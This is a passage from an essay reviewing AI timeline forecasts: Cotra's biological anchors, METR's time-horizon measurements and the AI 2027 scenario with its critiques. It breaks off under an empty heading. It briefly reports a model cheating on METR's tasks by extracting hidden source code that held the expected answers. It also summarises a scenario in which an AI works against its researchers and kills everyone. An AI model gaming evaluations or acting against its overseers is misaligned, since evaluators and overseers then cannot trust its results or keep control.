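In 2022, Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, and assumed that chips would improve more slowly and algorithms faster. The median moved only to about 2065, so the forecast seemed fairly robust. But some of his changes pushed the date earlier and others later, so we can't tell much from this test about what would happen if one input were badly wrong.

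### What the forecast got right and wrong

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026 and found that one input was badly wrong. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve about 30% a year, but they had improved about 200% a year. She had been roughly right about spending and the price of computing, which meant predicting the enormous data centres of the following years when the largest training run cost a few million dollars.

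Alexander drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which checked Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Davidson kept the idea that strong AI arrives when effective compute reaches some threshold, but let AI speed up its own development. As AI does more of the design of chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and companies spend more as the reward gets closer. This feedback moved the median estimate from 2053 to 2043.

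Using rates measured by Epoch AI, Crox found that effective compute was growing by a factor of about 10.7 a year. More computing contributed a factor of about 3.6, and better algorithms a factor of 3.0. With corrected inputs, Davidson's model gave a date of around 2030.

A simple calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, then:

years to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude = 12 ÷ log<sub>10</sub> *g*

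| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times | Cotra's long-run assumptions | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | The expected rate, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 5.6 times | Cotra's assumptions, but with measured algorithmic progress | 16.0 | 2036 |
| 10.7 times | Measured growth | 11.7 | 2031 |

Alexander gives 3.6 as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, but this looks like a slip, since it's also his figure for the measured growth in computing alone. Cotra's three trends multiply to about 2.5 times a year, and Crox gives about the same figure for Davidson. (Cotra expected spending to grow much faster than this before 2025, so the neat match with 2050 is partly luck.)

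Correcting the assumption about algorithms alone moves the date fourteen years earlier in this simple version. No plausible change to the anchors would move it as far. If strong AI needed a tenth of the computing Cotra thought, the date would be two and a half years earlier at the growth rate she expected, and less than one year earlier at the measured rate.

The move to 2030 comes only partly from better measurements. Crox also cut Davidson's training requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>, because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research. In his version, the measured growth rates alone move the date from 2040 to late 2034. The remaining shift to 2030 depends on his 2.5% estimate, which is hard to check.

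Alexander also says that the corrected date "matches the current vibes". It does, but those vibes could be wrong, and they depend on whom you ask. Alexander describes the current discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, while LEAP's experts, asked a few months after his essay, still gave a median of 2050 for their version of AGI. Nobody will know whether 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP was a good guess until strong AI exists.

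### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra acknowledged that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her estimate of it rested mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that recognise objects in photographs. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to do as well as AlexNet, the best program of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

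Cotra assumed a slower rate, with the compute needed to train transformative AI halving every two or three years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on image recognition, while nobody could work directly on making transformative AI more efficient because it did not yet exist. This was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Epoch AI later measured a threefold efficiency gain per year at the frontier of AI, which means the compute needed halves about every eight months.

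Alexander's explanation is that the measured rate depends heavily on how hard the task is. By 2019, matching a program from 2012 was easy and most of the possible savings had already been found, but there was still a lot of room to improve at the frontier.

In chess, too, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the goal. In a comment that Alexander quoted in his 2022 review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks much more important. But if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, algorithms look far more important, because the old ones could hardly reach that level with any amount of computing. Algorithmic progress therefore has no single true rate, which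 is a problem for a forecast that needs one.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain from algorithms higher still, at about sixfold a year. If that rate had held since 2020 and computing had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take nine years, ending in 2029.

### Is the brain the right thing to measure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The brain uses about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that strong AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That prediction seems silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that they probably use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we understand it less well.

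Karnofsky replied, in a passage Alexander quotes, that extrapolating from power consumption would be reasonable if AI got steadily better as it used more power, if it had become about as capable as an insect when it used as much power as one, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought these conditions were roughly true of computation.

I'd score this one mostly to Karnofsky, at least so far.

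Since 2020, AI has kept improving fairly predictably as effective compute has grown. This supports using computation to measure progress, but it doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much computation human-level AI needs.

Alexander notes that the odd anchors at either end roughly cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if you keep only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He can't tell whether that reflects good design or good luck. He also thinks the shortest horizons are ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. But this confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with how long it takes to get feedback in training. Models learned much of what they know by predicting the next token, which gives feedback almost at once, and they can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this makes Cotra's short-horizon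 anchor more plausible than it seemed in 2020.

The lifetime anchor has fared worse. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute has risen from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 to around 10<sup>30</sup>. That's a hundred times the lifetime anchor's typical requirement, and AI still can't do everything people can.

### Would a new idea make the calculation irrelevant?

Yudkowsky also thought that strong AI would come from some new approach, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't capture. He tested the assumption of a steady rate against the past. If algorithms double in efficiency every two or three years, they became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A lab should then be able to match any AI of 2021 using 2006 methods and fifty times as much computing. But the methods of 2006 struggled to train networks with even a dozen layers, so most of the extra computing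 would have been wasted.

Mark Xu, replying to the essay, suggested that more computing power helps each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which further progress requires a better algorithm. Carl Shulman added that researchers tend to find the better algorithm once they have enough computing power to experiment. If they're both right, progress can look smooth overall even though it depends on a series of new ideas.

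The need for new ideas could also make the date later. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might never produce strong AI, and the missing idea might take a century to find. Moravec's forecast had been too early, after all. Yudkowsky answered that learning methods fall somewhere between evolution, which finds things by chance, and a child, who learns a lot from each experience. He expected new ideas to move AI towards the child, which would reduce the computing needed.

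Alexander concluded in 2026 that no such revolution had happened. The closest thing was the 2024 arrival of models that reason at length before they answer, which he considers too small to count. Yudkowsky still seems to have been right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that AI would come sooner, either because deep learning worked quickly or because somebody found something better, and so far deep learning has worked quickly.

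### How much rests on one assumption?

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that most of the report had little effect on its answer, and that its length hid this. He saw the model as a complicated wrapper around Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper and faster chips. If chips keep improving for long enough, somebody will be able to afford any amount of computing, even enough to rerun evolution.

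Alexander never found this argument very convincing. Every forecast makes some assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and Cotra's model was still useful because it turned the trend into a date. Chips have also kept improving fast enough that Moore's law hasn't been the problem.

But nostalgebraist had also mentioned briefly, as his second example, that the figure for algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image recognition. He was right that the forecast depended on one or two numbers, and the figure for algorithmic progress was the one that proved wrong.

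Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra's model would have done better with a range of values for the rates at which prices and algorithms improve, as it had for the training requirement, instead of single values. In the simple calculation above, algorithmic progress of 1.3 times a year leads to 2050, and three times a year leads to 2036. A model that treated both rates as possible would have given much more weight to early dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the one Alexander now treats as the median.

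### A latest date rather than a best guess

Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful, for reasons he gave in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one gigantic model by trial and error is about the crudest way to build strong AI. If researchers find a cleverer way, strong AI will arrive sooner, so the date when the crude way becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when it will arrive. Nearly all of Cotra's anchors put that date within this century.

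The limit holds only if the crude method would work. One of the doubts Karnofsky lists is the difficulty of giving a model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. More computing power doesn't solve this problem for work whose results take years to check.

Most of the evidence since 2020 has pointed to dates earlier than 2050, so 2050 has held up well as an upper limit. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because it left out some obstacles, and too low for dates more than fifty years away. So far, its probabilities for the next few years look too low as well.

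The upper limit will also be tested sooner than Cotra expected. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would pass the evolution anchor's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about 2037. Growth will probably slow before then, because part of it comes from spending, and companies can't keep multiplying their budgets every year.

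## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can finish

Cotra's forecast starts from the amount of computing that goes into an AI system. A forecaster can also measure what AI can do each year and extend the trend. This requires a scale that works for models from both 2019 and 2026, but most tests are far too hard for the 2019 models or too easy for the 2026 ones.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a scale that ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On this scale, the length of task that AI could finish had doubled about every seven months for six years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called the scale "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and uses it as an input to its own forecasts.

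### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer marks every answer. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a stock-trade testing program run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

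METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR had no usable times, a researcher estimated the length.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

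chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals *h* ÷ 4<sup>1/β</sup>. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and β is about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes.

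A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. It usually finishes much faster than a person would.

### From two seconds to half a day

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between the two models, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time was still about seven months over the whole period, but it was 131 days (about 4.3 months) when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

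Part of this speed-up came from the new tasks. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. On the new suite, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, and it probably is, but the trend isn't very precise if it changes this much with the choice of tasks.

METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and people still quote that figure. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated the results of the strongest models, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these current figures from METR's data file:

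| Released | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7 to 10.4 h |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3 to 13.6 h |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3 to 60.6 h |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9 to 11.6 h |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1 to 12.8 h |
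| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (an early version) | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5 to 55.1 h |

METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated so often that METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates reliable. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

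As of October, METR's file had no horizon for any newer frontier model. The chart therefore stops in April 2026.

### When would AI reach a month?

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to tasks that take a month of working time, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI that can finish month-long tasks might be able to learn how a company works, as a new hire does.

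Reaching 167 hours takes log<sub>2</sub>(167 ÷ current horizon in hours) doublings. From 14.5 hours, that is log<sub>2</sub>(11.5), or about 3.5 doublings, which take 15 months at 4.3 months each or 25 months at seven months each. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 4.3 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---:|---|---|
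| Opus 4.6 as first reported (14.5 h) | 3.5 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Opus 4.6 as corrected (12.0 h) | 3.8 | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| Opus 4.6, bottom of its interval (5.3 h) | 5.0 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| Opus 4.6, top of its interval (60.6 h) | 1.5 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Mythos Preview (17.4 h) | 3.3 | June 2027 | March 2028 |

METR's correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by a sixth but moves the date by only a month or two. This tolerance for error is a strength of the method. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the date would be only 3.3 doublings later, or 14 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Such errors also tend to affect all models alike, because a suite that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

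The doubling time matters more than the starting point. If the 89-day rate continued, AI would reach a month in January 2027.

The seven-month column is also more optimistic than it looks, because it starts from Opus 4.6, which is well above the line that best fits all the models since 2019. Kwa and colleagues extended that line at a similar rate and got a later central estimate, mid-2029. If seven months is the true rate and Opus 4.6 is above the line partly because of luck or an unusually favourable set of tasks, their estimate is better.

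### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 60 hours because the suite has so few tasks that are hard for the model. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An extrapolation to 167 hours reaches more than five times the length of the longest task tested.

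The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry calculated that 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones that METR overestimated. Barry thinks correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although he's very unsure of that figure.

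Barry also tried leaving out the tasks that METR had made public. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did extremely well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

His oddest result came from recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Because removing a model's mistakes can lower its score, the exact score doesn't deserve much attention.

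Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, agrees. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), he wrote that he couldn't say whether Opus 4.5's real horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He stands by the long-run trend because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in timing them can't change the slope much. But he also passes on a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025. That is a serious problem for anyone relying on the 4.3-month rate, because the evidence for it comes from that period.

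### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks, unlike most jobs, come with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both.

If this holds for real work, messiness pushes back the forecast dates but doesn't invalidate the extrapolation. It may not hold, because a computer can score even the messiest task in the suite. Kwa and colleagues say their results don't rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

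Real jobs also depend on knowing the background. When METR tested AI on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, like the contractors. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would equal 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by somebody who knows the project. At 4.3 months per doubling, AI would need another 10 to 18 months to make up the difference.

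The gaps between fields are even larger. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer from what's on the screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. Closing a gap of that size takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the faster rate and three to four at the slower one. METR's main trend comes from a field where AI is strongest, so it doesn't measure progress in the weakest fields, which the date of strong AI depends on.

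In some fields the method may not work. On a set of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly track the hours involved, didn't predict whether AI could do it. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Another objection is that AI companies train their models on exactly these kinds of task. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, noted that only 14 tasks then covered the range that mattered most, and most of them were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises. OpenAI had said publicly that it was working on both. The post argues that the trend is unlikely to generalise because it "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on", though it doesn't accuse anyone of aiming at METR's chart.

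Kwa largely concedes the point. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, and he says such tasks are hard to make. But the companies' focus on software is also a reason to expect the trend to continue in software.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes the same split in the companies' internal models. The models could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement. So AI may be close to finishing month-long tasks in one kind of work while still struggling with afternoon-long tasks in another.

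### Is half the time good enough?

Few employers would keep someone who failed half their assignments. Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that METR can't measure such high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests a simple way to think about reliability. Suppose an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in every minute. Its chance of success is then:

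chance of success = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

Under this rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do four-hour tasks 80% of the time and ten-minute tasks 99% of the time.

The gaps that METR measures are wider than this. The 80% horizon is about a sixth of the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview and a tenth for Opus 4.6. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, about GPT-5's horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have taken GPT-5 only from about half of these tasks to about two thirds, even with a perfect way to pick out the right answer.

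Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% also makes the date later. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month of work. The horizon would reach a month in May 2028 at the faster rate and August 2029 at the slower one, assuming that the 80% and 50% horizons keep growing at the same pace, as they did in Kwa and colleagues' data.

Statisticians disagree about the 80% figures. Barry found that other reasonable curves could double them for recent models. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, thinks they are about ten times too high. He argues that METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty and ignores how much difficulty varies. For Opus 4.6, the resulting estimates range from seven minutes to over two hours.

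### Exponential or faster?

Extrapolating this way assumes a constant doubling time. METR defends that assumption on the grounds that an exponential fitted the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and that growth has shown no sign of slowing since.

But there's a good argument that growth will eventually speed up. A system that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system is possible, the doubling time must get shorter at some point.

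This would be hard to notice early on. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, the next doubling took 4.3 months, and each one after that took 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would reach a month in April 2027, only two months sooner than under steady doubling. But infinitely many doublings would fit into the 43 months (4.3 ÷ 0.1) after February 2026, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. Under steady doubling, it would be about six working years by then.

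Moss found the same problem in METR's real data. Four shapes of growth, including steady exponential growth and accelerating growth, fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for a horizon of 125 years. The 95% interval was June 2031 to October 2033 for steady growth and July 2028 to March 2032 for accelerating growth. The AI Futures Project's model forecasts the arrival of the first Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers. According to Kwa, changing only the model's assumption about acceleration can move that date anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

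Kwa and colleagues expect growth in task length to slow if companies can't keep increasing their computing power as quickly as they have, although better algorithms might make up for some of the shortfall.

Whether AI progress is steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI from which models had solved it, then compared that with how long the task took people. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

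Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length. But they see no reason tasks longer than a day should follow the same pattern. If difficulty flattens again between 30 and 167 hours, AI could cross that gap in one release, but if it rises steeply, the crossing could take years.

### Which horizon is human level?

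People also have limits on the length of tasks they can finish. In Kwa and colleagues' study, the professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or about 51%. Many of the failures had nothing to do with ability, so we can't conclude that skilled engineers fail half the time. Still, a 50% success rate for AI looks less poor by comparison.

One could therefore define human level by the task length at which AI's success rate falls below people's. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* did this for Opus 4.5 and got the figure in its title, about 845,000 years, because the two success curves were so close that they hardly crossed. Assuming that better-motivated people would have done twice as well on the longest tasks cuts the figure to 36 minutes. A measure this sensitive to one assumption isn't much use for judging today's AI. However,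 the post found that the same assumption moved its estimate of when AI reaches human level on METR's tasks only from early to late 2026.

That date is earlier than most of the dates for a one-month horizon, and none of them is a date for strong AI. The comparison covers only tidy software tasks, done by people who were new to the project and had little reason to persist. A one-month horizon is a more demanding standard. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI able to outdo most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would also surpass people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant an AI that can do this across tasks in general, and METR's horizons cover only software and research tasks.

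foxphilip suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that even very complex problems in a field may split into pieces that would each take a person a year, so an AI with a one-year horizon might be able to solve anything people can in that field. But METR's tasks are hard to split, and some long projects may be hard to split at any point. For example, a company's founder can't hand the tenth year of work to someone who knows nothing about the first nine.

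Most month-long projects also involve other people, while METR's tasks are all designed for one worker. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project without feedback. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks have the AI interact with a person.

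## AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed it

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, used METR's trend to support a much bolder forecast than METR's own. It describes, month by month, how AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far better than people at every kind of thinking by the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The authors have since replaced the model behind the date and moved their own forecasts later, then earlier again.

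### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025, AI agents can order a burrito but are too unreliable to catch on. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. A week of research then produces as much progress as a week and a half used to. The speed-up grows through 2027:

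| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---:|
| January | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 times normal |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 times |
| September | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | 50 times |
| December | Superintelligence, much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | not given |

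In March, OpenBrain has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times faster. Experiments still need time on scarce chips, and Agent-3 isn't yet good at choosing which ones to run. The speed-up applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so when algorithmic progress is ten times faster in June, AI as a whole improves about five times faster.

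Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February, and in the autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year rather than the median. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He added that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to test. By publication, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, three years after the scenario's date. The authors thought the events of 2027 could easily take five times as long, or a fifth of the time.

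### The first timeline model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) present a model, built with the forecasting group FutureSearch, to accompany the predicted date of the superhuman coder. To meet their high bar, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

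Their simpler method extends METR's time horizons. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would keep taking 4.5 months, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. In the accelerating case:

months needed for *n* doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ 0.1

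The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was six weeks. The table shows what their figures imply, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and before the model's other adjustments.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Date with steady doubling | Date with accelerating doubling |
|---|---:|---|---|
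| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |

The model then added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better AI systems than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up the research along the way. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

The forecasters' preferred method starts from an AI that does extremely well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which gives FutureSearch's side, such an AI could handle realistic coding jobs of about 500 lines that take a skilled person eight hours. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to overcome each difficulty that real work adds, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Leaving out the time needed to handle longer tasks, Jurkovic's estimates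 add up to about 17 months at the 2024 pace of progress, Lifland's to 24 and FutureSearch's to 62. One of the biggest disagreements was about working without ready-made tests, which Jurkovic thought would take three months to solve and FutureSearch eighteen. FutureSearch's overall median was 2033.

### A curve that ignores where it starts

titotal, the forum member who also objected to the wording of LEAP's results, is a computational physicist. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), he went through the model's code and concluded that it was "pretty bad".

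He mainly criticized the accelerating curve. The formula above never gives more than 45 months, however many doublings are needed, so the horizon always reaches infinity by the end of 2028. Cutting AI's horizon in March 2025 from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but delays Lifland's date in the accelerating case by only eight months. When a Reddit user made this change in the full model, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

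Measurements of AI's current abilities give very little support to a forecast that hardly depends on them, although an infinite horizon isn't absurd in itself.

The date depends far more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure the forecasters fixed without allowing for uncertainty. At 5%, Lifland's ten-year horizon arrives in June 2029 instead of April 2028. At 20%, it arrives in January 2027. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched it almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

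The presentation also had problems. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely as their prediction didn't come from the model. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own guesses. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated the speed-up from AI tools at 3–30%.

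Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and their choice of curve fairly arbitrary. But they thought that AI forecasts have to include factors nobody can measure yet, and that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility. Lifland challenged critics to build a better model. He had already revised the existing one, which now gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder and a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027.

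That is a reasonable argument for taking 2027 seriously, but it doesn't defend the model, because the probabilities came mostly from the forecasters' judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

They also reported a bug in how the code calculated AI's growing contribution to research. If AI makes research 1.1 times faster now and will eventually make it 8.5 times faster, only the excess over 1 should grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the speed-up should be 1.87, but the code grew the whole multiplier exponentially, which gave 3.06 and moved the median by about nine months. The bug probably also explains titotal's odd result for 2022. With the correct formula, the speed-up can't fall below 1, however far back you run the model.

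### Three milestones and a later date

In December 2025 the authors, by then working as the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into stages, using these milestones:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the company's AI research, including the choice of what to study.
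- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of intellectual work.

Only the last of these is strong AI. An Automated Coder might be hopeless at chemistry or running a meeting, and it's a somewhat easier target than the old superhuman coder. It gets most of the attention because the authors expect everything afterwards to happen quickly. How quickly depends largely on "research taste", meaning skill at picking experiments and learning from them. If AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Otherwise progress can stall until more computing power arrives.

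The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Little of the change came from new evidence about AI.

Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain mistakes he hadn't found. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

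Newspapers reported a much larger change of mind. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the articles contained substantial errors. It explains that four newspapers had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's median. Lifland's median had moved only about two years, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to mid-2032 for an Automated Coder.

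### Earlier again in 2026

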